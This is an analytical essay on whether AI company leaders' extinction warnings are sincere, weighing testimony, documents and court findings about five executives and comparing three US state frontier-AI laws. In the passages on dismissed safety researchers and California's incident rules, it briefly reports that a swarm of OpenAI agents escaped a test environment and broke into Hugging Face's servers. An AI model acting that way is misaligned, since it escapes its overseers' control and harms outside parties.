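Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk have all said that AI could lead to human extinction. Company heads rarely say this about their own products, and people explain the warnings in three ways. The leaders may believe the warnings. They may be using them as advertising, since a technology that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Or they may want *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, such as rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

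David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, made the third charge on 14 October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had published an essay describing himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

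Sacks has his own interests, since venture capitalists make money from startups, but this doesn't make his charge false. The three explanations can also overlap, because a leader can believe a warning and profit from it. It is more useful to ask whether the leader would still give the warning if it weren't profitable. Four tests help to answer this question.

The first is what the person said before they stood to profit from saying it. Musk wrote in 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, nine years before he founded xAI. In 2016, while a researcher at Google, Amodei co-wrote a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. Altman warned in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. But by the end of that year he was raising money for OpenAI. According to the New Yorker's 2026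 investigation of Altman, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, Altman persuaded Musk to contribute by arguing that Google should not be the one to build advanced AI. His warning is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Musk's or Amodei's.

The second test is what the leader said in private. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top one concerned a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, a responsible rival that came close to building human-level AI. Someone who only wanted to advertise would have had little reason to make this demand in private. But private statements can also be sales pitches. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build human-level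 AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things."

The third test is what the leader has done against their own interests. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. In August a federal court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The refusal did real harm to the company, but it also won the company admirers, and it concerned how people use AI rather than the danger that AI escapes their control. Musk does worse on this test. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he incorporated xAI in the same month. A pause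 would have done him almost no harm, since he had no model to train, and it would have held back his future rivals.

Warnings about AI can hurt a company's business. Amodei used to warn that AI could wipe out a large share of white-collar jobs, but more recently he has described it as multiplying what people produce. Altman has changed his message in a similar way, as both men's companies prepare to sell shares to the public, according to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. If gloomy predictions attracted investors, this would be an odd time to tone them down. The change is therefore evidence that the earlier warnings were not mere advertising. It is also evidence that commercial pressure affects what both men say now, though they may have changed their minds.

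The last test is to compare the leader's statements with those of other executives whose companies have similar interests. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia all profit when customers believe that AI is powerful, but their chief executives have mostly played down the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had expected it to protect them from smaller competitors.

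This test shows that warnings are not an obvious way to sell AI to customers, but a young company also has to attract staff and donors. OpenAI's early programmers took large pay cuts to work for a nonprofit that promised to put safety first, whereas Nadella didn't need such promises to recruit people. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI, and Jan Leike, who led the team, later told the New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

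Sacks's charge is harder to test, because a sincere person and a schemer would both ask for regulation, though they should want different rules. In August 2026 Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported policies that slow down the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. Anyone can check this by reading the bills to see which companies they bind. He also supports a body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it oversees. Critics could reasonably say this invites regulatory capture, and supporters could reply that such a body can hire people who understand the technology.

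On this evidence, Musk and Amodei probably believed their warnings when they first made them, and the evidence that Altman believed his is a little weaker. What someone believed in 2015 doesn't show why he gives the same warning today, or why he has stopped giving it.

### Four kinds of evidence, and what they show about Altman

Evidence about a leader's honesty varies in strength. A *finding* is the decision of a court or other body that examined the matter. *Sworn testimony* comes from a witness who could go to prison for lying but may still be mistaken or biased. A *document* from the time shows what its author wrote, which may not be true. An *allegation* is any other accusation, however well informed the accuser. The same scale has to apply to evidence for and against a leader.

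When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI). The statement is an allegation on this scale because the board gave no examples. But it deserves more weight than a stranger's opinion, since board members knew what he had told them.

Altman returned within days, and a new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. In its summary of the review, OpenAI blamed a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. The firm found that the board had acted within its discretion, but quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This is weak evidence of his honesty, because the company paid for the review and never published a full report, and because conduct can be dishonest without requiring dismissal.

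In sworn testimony at the 2026 trial, Helen Toner, a former board member, described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, testified that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he had collected the evidence for it at the board's request (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

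Murati also made the most specific accusation. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the company's safety board. Asked whether that was true, she answered "No", as Peters reports in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied*. Her claim is more useful than testimony about a pattern because it can be checked. A message from the lawyers showing what they had decided would be stronger evidence than several more witnesses to Altman's character.

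The witnesses are not independent. Toner said that the board began to consider dismissing Altman after Sutskever came to her with his concerns, and Sutskever said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Their combined testimony is therefore stronger evidence than one witness's would be, but weaker than that of three independent witnesses. Amodei reached a similar view years earlier and was never close to Sutskever, so his account is more independent, though it is not sworn.

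The interests of Altman's critics also matter, and they are mixed. Sutskever, Murati and Amodei each went on to found a competing AI company. Shivon Zilis, another former board member who testified to having raised concerns, works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But Sutskever still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI when he testified, so he stood to lose money if he damaged the company. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart, and Sutskever signed the letter asking for Altman's return for much the same reason. So even the people who called Altman deceptive had a reason to keep him, but it was the company's survival, not his honesty.

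For their New Yorker investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on interviews and internal documents, including notes by Amodei and memos by Sutskever. They wrote that neither set of papers "contains a smoking gun", and described many smaller incidents, such as Altman allegedly offering the same job to two people. In his notes on the Microsoft deal, Amodei wrote that a new provision let Microsoft block mergers, which undermined the clause at the top of his list. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman told the magazine that he didn't remember this.

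The investigation's best evidence may be OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power, because the company made it publicly and gave a specific figure. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that it got between 1% and 2%. These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for profitable work. But the company could answer the main allegation by publishing how much computing power the team received.

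Altman denies being dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked him under oath whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so" (DW). He called the New Yorker's article "incendiary", but in the same statement admitted to "being conflict-averse" and to having handled the conflict with the old board badly (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*).

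His admission suggests another motive for the conduct Murati described. He may have told colleagues what they wanted to hear to avoid conflict, rather than to play them off against each other. To tell which, we would look at when the contradictions occurred. Someone avoiding conflict would contradict himself whenever a conversation became awkward, even when he had nothing to gain, while a schemer would do it mostly when it got him money or control. The New Yorker reported incidents of both kinds. The motive hardly matters to a colleague who has to decide whether to rely on his word.

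In Kelley's terms, the evidence points to Altman's character, since the witnesses describe repeated conduct that affected many people. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also brought up criticism from earlier in Altman's career. It is still unclear whether others in his position would act the same way. One board member told the New Yorker that people hardly ever combine a strong wish to please with so little concern about deceiving others. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Altman, replies that the combination is fairly common and that Altman is an extreme case of it.

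### The same standard for five leaders

The table gives what seem to be the strongest documented items for and against each leader, with the kind of evidence first.

| Leader | Against | In favour | Reply to the item against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Sworn testimony: Murati said he lied to her about whether a model needed a safety review | Documents: he and his co-founders refused to give Musk control in 2017, though Musk was their main funder | Sworn testimony: he doesn't think he has misled people in business |
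| Amodei | Document: Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Finding: a court ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully against his company, which had refused its terms | Public statement: no company can slow down alone |
| Hassabis | Documents: he signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, and in 2025 co-wrote the post that announced the end of Google's ban on weapons work | Document: DeepMind gave away predicted structures for about 200 million proteins | Public statement: democracies should lead in AI, and global competition has grown |
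| Musk | Finding: a judge ruled in 2022 that he had recklessly made a false statement to Tesla's investors | Documents: he gave OpenAI about $38 million as a donation, without receiving shares | Sworn testimony: he believed that a Saudi fund had agreed to pay |
| Zuckerberg | Document: an internal Meta memo records approval to train AI on a library of pirated books, after staff took the question to "MZ" | Document: Meta let anyone download its Llama models | Sworn testimony: he hadn't really heard of the library |

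Most of these items need qualification. The false statement the judge attributed to Musk was his 2018 tweet that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. In 2023 a jury decided that he was not liable for investors' losses. The tweet had nothing to do with AI, but it helps answer Kelley's second question, whether a person acts the same way in other situations.

Hassabis can say he has kept his pledge, because ending a ban on weapons work is not the same as building a weapon that chooses its own targets. DeepMind's free release of the protein structures helped many biologists. It also brought DeepMind publicity, and Hassabis had by then founded a company that uses the same technology to develop drugs.

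Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta gave its models away because it didn't want to depend on a competitor's technology and made its money in other ways. Giving them away is therefore poor evidence of generosity, but his explanation is some evidence of candour. The memo about pirated books doesn't prove that he personally gave the approval, and his sworn answer is hard to reconcile with the memo only if he did.

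OpenAI lost its main donor by refusing to give Musk control, so the refusal is strong evidence of some motive. That motive could have been principle, since Altman testified that nobody should control human-level AI alone, or rivalry, since he and Musk had both wanted to be chief executive. Musk's donation is similarly ambiguous, because within two years of OpenAI's founding he was asking for control of what he had paid for. Axios reports that when other OpenAI leaders emailed him about their worries in 2017, he replied "I've had enough". Altman testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

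The table compares the five leaders fairly only on conduct that an outsider could have discovered about any of them. It does not rank them by honesty, because Altman's former colleagues had to testify and Hassabis's did not.

### Two events that fit opposite motives

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

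OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It did not publish the details. The three gave their side in a letter and in posts online. Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, but that it had given her access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's latest model to a news site, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI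 over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Whether a company was enforcing its rules or trying to silence critics, it would have dismissed the researchers, cited the rules and kept the details private, partly for legal reasons. We can't tell which it was from the researchers' reaction either, since people who had broken a rule in good faith would also feel punished for caring about safety. All three accounts are allegations, as is OpenAI's.

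Asking Kelley's first question would help. If OpenAI has dismissed staff outside the safety teams for similar breaches, the rule is the more likely reason. If others did the same and kept their jobs, the researchers' account becomes more probable. It would also help to have a record of Wang's request to the IT department and to know whether METR still has the same access. But none of this would reveal Altman's own motive unless it showed that he took part in the decision. Korbak described a meeting with the head of safety, not with Altman.

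The second event is a pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to each give 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropic causes. At the latest private price, their shares were worth about $99 billion, which puts the pledge at about $79 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). In its share sale documents, published in October 2026, Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders have not decided when they will give the money or who will receive it.

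The founders will keep their votes through a company they own together, which will hold a single special share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and pays nothing. Each founder has a say in how to use it as long as he or she keeps 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the time of the sale, so a founder could give away 98% of them and still help control the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if a majority of the founders can't agree, the special share follows the votes of the public shareholders.

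The founders may care little for money and want to protect the company's mission from investors who would put profit first, or they may care about power. After giving away 80%, each founder would still have nearly $3 billion on average, and someone that rich may well prefer control of a leading AI company to another $11 billion. Founders with either motive would sign the pledge and keep the votes. Without some such arrangement, Amodei would have little influence as a shareholder, because he owned only about 2% of the company in August (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*).

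Kelley's question about other people in the same position has different answers for the special share and the pledge. Founders often keep control, and 15 of the 31 American technology companies that held initial public offerings in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The special share is therefore weak evidence about these founders in particular. Pledging 80% is much rarer and so could be stronger evidence, but a revocable pledge costs nothing until someone pays it, and even a founder who never meant to give might sign one for the publicity. Large, irrevocable gifts would be strong evidence against greed, though they would not rule out a desire for power.

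An independent trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees are not the founders. This part of the plan is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the founders want only power, because people who wanted only control would not have given that away. A sceptic can answer that investors and staff liked the trust when the company was young, and that the founders lose little by sharing power with trustees who rarely oppose them.

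### One case in numbers

The likelihood ratios below compare the claim that Amodei believes the dangers he warns about with the alternative that he doesn't and warns only for gain. They illustrate how two reasonable readers might judge the evidence and are not measurements. Evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against his sincerity.

| Evidence | Sympathetic reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
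| He warns about AI in public while running Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| He made safety demands in private at OpenAI | 4 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| All four multiplied together | 9 | 0.6 |

Both readers give the public warnings a ratio of 1, since a sincere person and a pretender would be equally likely to issue them. Yet people argue about these warnings more than any other evidence. The sympathetic reader thinks a pretender would have had no reason to make private demands. The sceptic notes that the account of those demands comes from Amodei himself, and that he might have used safety to gain an advantage in a struggle with Altman. The sceptic also thinks a company seeking a reputation for principle would have refused the department just as readily. Both count the dropped promise against him, but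 the sympathetic reader blames the race for most of it.

The result also depends on how likely each reader thought sincerity was before looking at any of this.

| Prior chance that he is sincere | After the sympathetic reading | After the sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 38% |
| 80% | 97% | 71% |

If two people read the evidence the same way but start at 20% and 80%, their odds differ by a factor of 16 both before and after they see it. If they start from the same prior but read the evidence differently, their odds end up a factor of 15 apart. The prior and the evidence therefore matter about equally in this example, and people can waste a lot of time arguing about the one they already agree on.

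Agreement can be misleading too. Someone who starts at 20% and reads the evidence sympathetically ends at 69%, while someone who starts at 80% and reads it sceptically ends at 71%. They would give a pollster nearly the same answer, even though they disagree about where to start and how strong the evidence is. If a new document undermined the account of the private demands, the first person would change her mind much more than the second.

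Disagreements about the evidence are easier to settle than disagreements about the prior. The two readers differ most over the refusal, which one rates at 3 and the other at 1. Messages from the days before it could show whether Anthropic's leaders expected to gain from it. The prior should come from how often executives who warn about their own products believe what they say, but few executives have ever given such warnings. Tobacco executives did the opposite and denied dangers that their companies' research had confirmed. A reader who starts at 20% because "executives lie" may be relying on cases in which executives falsely claimed a product was safe.

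Multiplying also assumes that the items are independent. If Amodei is stubborn, that could explain both the private demands and the refusal, and together they would count for less than 4 × 3. The calculation also treats sincerity as all or nothing, but a leader may believe in a danger and still exaggerate how soon it will arrive.

### Good motives, competence and restraint

Even a leader who is 97% likely to be sincere may be bad at the job. Suppose the board members who dismissed Altman acted only out of concern for OpenAI's mission. They still gave important partners and staff no notice, according to WilmerHale, and had not heard Altman's side. Within days they had to take him back, and most of them lost their seats. Sutskever, who had helped start the effort to remove Altman, later said he regretted his part. If Altman did deserve dismissal, the board's poor preparation made it harder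 for anyone to remove him later.

Restraint is another quality to assess, and sincere fear of AI can weaken it. Someone who believes that AI is extremely dangerous, and that he is more careful than his rivals, has a reason to build it first and keep control of it. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and Amodei left OpenAI because he distrusted Altman. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make the right decision when others couldn't see that it was right. If this is accurate, Musk could have been sincere in his warnings and still have been a bad person to put in charge.

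A decision can also look like restraint when it was made for other reasons. The New Yorker reported that in OpenAI's early years its executives discussed a plan to make governments, perhaps including Russia's and China's, compete to fund the company. Greg Brockman says that he wasn't serious, but documents from the time suggest that others were. The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about resigning. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy, thought that Altman had always given more weight to losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. By the rule at the start of this section, dropping the plan is weak evidence of the executives' restraint, because unrestrained executives would also have wanted to keep their staff.

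A leader gives better evidence of his motives when he holds back although nobody could have stopped him. Anthropic's founders have set up a trust whose directors can outvote them on the board, and they will show restraint if they accept a decision by those directors that denies them something they badly want.

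## Decide how much to rely on a leader's character

A shop owner may be sure that a new cashier is honest and still count the till every evening. The evidence may show that someone is probably honest, but the decision to rely on their honesty also depends on what there is to gain or lose.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose an investor is thinking of putting money into Dr Hale's company. Compared with leaving the money in a bank, she gains B if Dr Hale keeps her trust and loses L if Dr Hale breaks it. If p is the chance that Dr Hale keeps it, investing pays on average when

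p × B > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L / (B + L)

If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, investing is worthwhile on average only if the chance that Dr Hale is trustworthy is above 90%. With $10,000 to gain and $90,000 to lose, an investor who puts that chance at 85% would expect to lose $5,000 on average, and one who puts it at 95% would expect to gain $5,000. The first investor can think that Dr Hale is very probably trustworthy and still be right to keep her money in the bank.

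The p in this formula is the chance that a leader will do what they are trusted to do on a particular matter, which can be much lower than the chance that they are honest. One reader in the last section ended up 97% sure that Amodei believes his warnings. Suppose a sincere leader has a 60% chance of keeping a promise to pause while rivals race ahead, and an insincere leader has a 10% chance. That reader should then put the chance that Amodei would keep such a promise at 58.5%, and complete certainty about his sincerity would raise it only to 60%.

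The threshold also rises with the stakes. If the loss is 999 times the gain, as it might be when a mistake could kill thousands of people, p has to be above 99.9%. Someone who starts at 90% would need evidence more than 111 times as probable from a leader who will keep trust as from one who won't. The board minutes that helped Dr Hale were only 10 times as probable.

An investor who isn't sure enough can decline to invest. A member of the public can stop using ChatGPT, but can't opt out of the risk that some company's model helps a stranger make a weapon, so the practical question for the public is which checks to demand. A check can raise p, because a leader who expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. It can also reduce L. If an auditor would discover a fraud at Dr Hale's company early enough to limit the investor's loss to $10,000, the investor would need to be only 50% sure.

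### Hume's maxim

David Hume discusses a general version of this problem in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He accepts the maxim that in designing a government "every man must be supposed a knave", meaning someone who pursues only his private interest. He admits that it seems strange for a maxim to be true in politics when it is "false in fact".

Hume gives two reasons why it holds anyway. First, concern for their honour restrains people much less in a group than when they act alone, because a man's own party will approve of whatever serves it and he soon learns to despise what his opponents say. Similarly, an executive who would never lie to enrich himself may shade the truth for a company that he and his colleagues believe in. Second, assemblies decide by majority, so if 51 of 100 senators vote for their own interests, the senate acts as if all 100 did.

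Following a rule based on this maxim doesn't require accusing anybody. Suppose that 20 of a city's 1,000 insurance brokers falsify records, that each of the 20 costs clients $100,000 a year, and that an annual audit would prevent this at a cost of $1,000 per broker. Auditing all 1,000 costs $1 million and saves clients $2 million, although 980 of the brokers are honest. Thomson objected to holding one person liable based on a group's statistics, but an honest broker who is audited loses only an afternoon. The regulator also doesn't have to decide which brokers look suspicious, which avoids the arguments about reference classes.

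Hume thought a constitution needed honest people. In his day the House of Commons controlled the money, so it could have seized the powers of the king and the lords. He thought it held back partly because the Crown could give offices to members, and partly because the "honest and disinterested part of the house" helped the Crown. So if rules for knaves made honest people less honest, those rules would weaken something the system needs.

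### Can suspicion make people worse?

In his 1997 article *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, the economist Bruno Frey argued that people who willingly do the right thing may lose that willingness when the law treats them as if they wouldn't do it. Economists call this *crowding out*.

In a 2006 experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, demanding a minimum gift could lead people to give less. One player in each pair had 120 points and the other had none. Each point the first player gave away was worth two to the second, who could either leave the gift up to the first player or insist on a minimum. When the possible minimum was 5 points, the first players gave about 25 on average if left free and about 12 if their partner insisted. When it was 10, they gave about 23 if left free and 18 if their partner insisted. Many of them took the demand as a sign of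 distrust.

But with a minimum of 20, they gave about 17 when left free to choose and 25 when their partner imposed it, so a strict enough rule raised giving despite the resentment. Players gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum than when their partner did, which suggests they minded the partner's distrust more than the limit. A law that binds every large AI developer doesn't single anyone out, so it should cause less resentment than a demand aimed at one company. In 2012 another team repeated the experiment with the two lower minimums and found the resentment was usually too small to cancel the benefit of control.

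The players had small sums at stake, and companies may respond differently. The result for the lowest minimum is still a warning about weak laws, because a company that used to do more than the law requires might start to treat compliance as enough. But competition was already pushing AI companies away from good conduct before any of these laws took effect, as when OpenAI loosened its framework in 2025. A rule that binds every company removes some of that pressure.

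### Three state laws

Three American states have passed such rules. The strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with an extremely large amount of computing power (more than 10^26 operations). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state's governor signed the final version in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July.

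| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

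All three laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on its risk assessments when it releases a new model. They also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to check what the companies say about them.

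An outsider can therefore check whether a company has published a framework and, to some extent, whether the company follows it. The company still decides which dangers to test for and how much risk is too much. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives a company that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. That rule would not stop a company from dropping a promise to pause, as long as it did so openly.

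California's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the incident fits another category in the law, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the state said the incident fell below the threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state can still use other laws. In November its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

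Whistleblower rules help with conduct that leaves no public trace. In California, a large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company, and it doesn't have to pass a complaint about a director to that director. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But Winshell (2025) points out in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who the rules protect. The rules cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents, and only reports to the authorities or to certain people in the company. They don't cover reports to an outside evaluator like METR, with which Tomek Korbak was in contact.

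New York's law has no such protection, but it lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules. It also requires a privately held developer to tell that office who owns 5% or more of it (New York State Senate, 2026).

Illinois goes furthest, as the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The version that the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and from making payment depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the company may require them to read these on its premises and take no notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

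The company still chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen. The Senate's version never requires a developer to change auditors, although new auditors helped expose more fraud at Andersen's other clients. The auditor checks only whether the company has met the law's requirements, which mostly means following a framework the company wrote itself.

The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and far less for the largest developers. If one concealed incident in three came to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, the expected fine for a first concealment would be about $333,000. A company that could gain more than that by hiding an incident would be restrained mainly by concern for its reputation, fear of other lawsuits and its leaders' consciences. Only the attorney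 general can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The legislatures of California and New York admitted that their laws leave something to trust, both writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers" taking due care. None of the three laws gives outsiders a direct way to check whether a chief executive tells the board the truth, and none requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

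The leaders themselves have proposed stronger checks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want outsiders to test the most capable models before release. Amodei proposed a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases, though he has also supported an industry-funded body. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would start with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed an international forum that would certify companies and countries. Critics again fear regulatory capture. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would spare startups the cost of certification, but it would leave a small company with a dangerous model largely unchecked.

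### What is lost by treating everyone alike

If the public assumes the worst of every company, no company has a reason to be better than the rest. BMW lost American buyers after Volkswagen cheated, regardless of what BMW's own engineers had done. *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, by the economist Jean Tirole (1996), explains how this can trap a whole group in bad behavior. It treats a group's reputation as the combined effect of what its members have done, when outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly.

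Tirole had circulated the model as a working paper in 1993. In it, a buyer meets a supplier she doesn't know and can give him either a valuable job or a minor one, where cheating would hurt her less. She offers the valuable job only if the chance that he will behave honestly is above a threshold, which is again L / (B + L). B is what she gains by offering the valuable job to someone honest, and L is what she loses by offering it to a cheat. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when it pays.

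Suppose that 40 of 100 suppliers are always honest, 10 always cheat and 50 are opportunists. Half of all cheats have records that look clean, and buyers need to be 90% sure that a supplier won't cheat. The same suppliers could then produce two different outcomes.

- The opportunists behave honestly. Of the 95 suppliers with clean-looking records, 90 are honest, or about 95%, so buyers trust a clean record. The opportunists keep theirs clean because it brings them valuable work.
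- The opportunists cheat. Of the 70 suppliers with clean-looking records, only 40 are honest, or 57%, so buyers offer everyone minor jobs. A clean record now earns nothing, so the opportunists go on cheating and the buyers' suspicion is correct.

Tirole writes that general suspicion makes honesty "a low-yield investment". In his example, a single period of widespread cheating is enough to move a group from low corruption to lasting high corruption. Newcomers who have never cheated are distrusted too, so they start cheating, and a brief crackdown doesn't reverse the damage. He warns that this is only an example and that he hasn't proved corruption generally rises faster than it falls.

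Based on these figures, better records or smaller potential losses for buyers could end the trap. If only 5% of cheats looked clean, 93% of suppliers with clean-looking records would be honest even if every opportunist cheated. Buyers would then start trusting clean records, giving opportunists a reason to keep theirs clean. Alternatively, if L, the amount a buyer can lose, were no bigger than B, the threshold would be at most 50%, and the 57% would be enough.

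The AI industry differs from Tirole's group because it has a few famous members instead of many unknown ones. Large customers and potential employees can study each company. But the CNBC poll suggested that many members of the public can't tell the companies apart, so a company that spends money on safety to win their trust may be wasting the money.

Laws that apply to every AI company can make the companies easier or harder to judge. Before these laws existed, publishing a safety framework was some evidence that a company took the danger seriously. Once the law requires a framework, publishing one shows only that the company obeys the law. But the laws also make frameworks easier to compare and false statements about them riskier.

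How states handle incident reports matters more. All three states keep these reports out of public records and plan to publish only anonymous totals. This protects trade secrets and security, and may make companies more willing to report. But the public won't be able to tell a company with no incidents from one with ten, which is what traps the suppliers in Tirole's model. Publishing a yearly count of incidents for each named company would give careful companies something to gain.

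Illinois's audit reports will name the companies, so from 2028 customers should be able to see which developers follow their own rules. The reports could still be misleading, because a company that promises little could pass easily while one with demanding rules could fail. Readers will have to compare the rules as well as the audit results.
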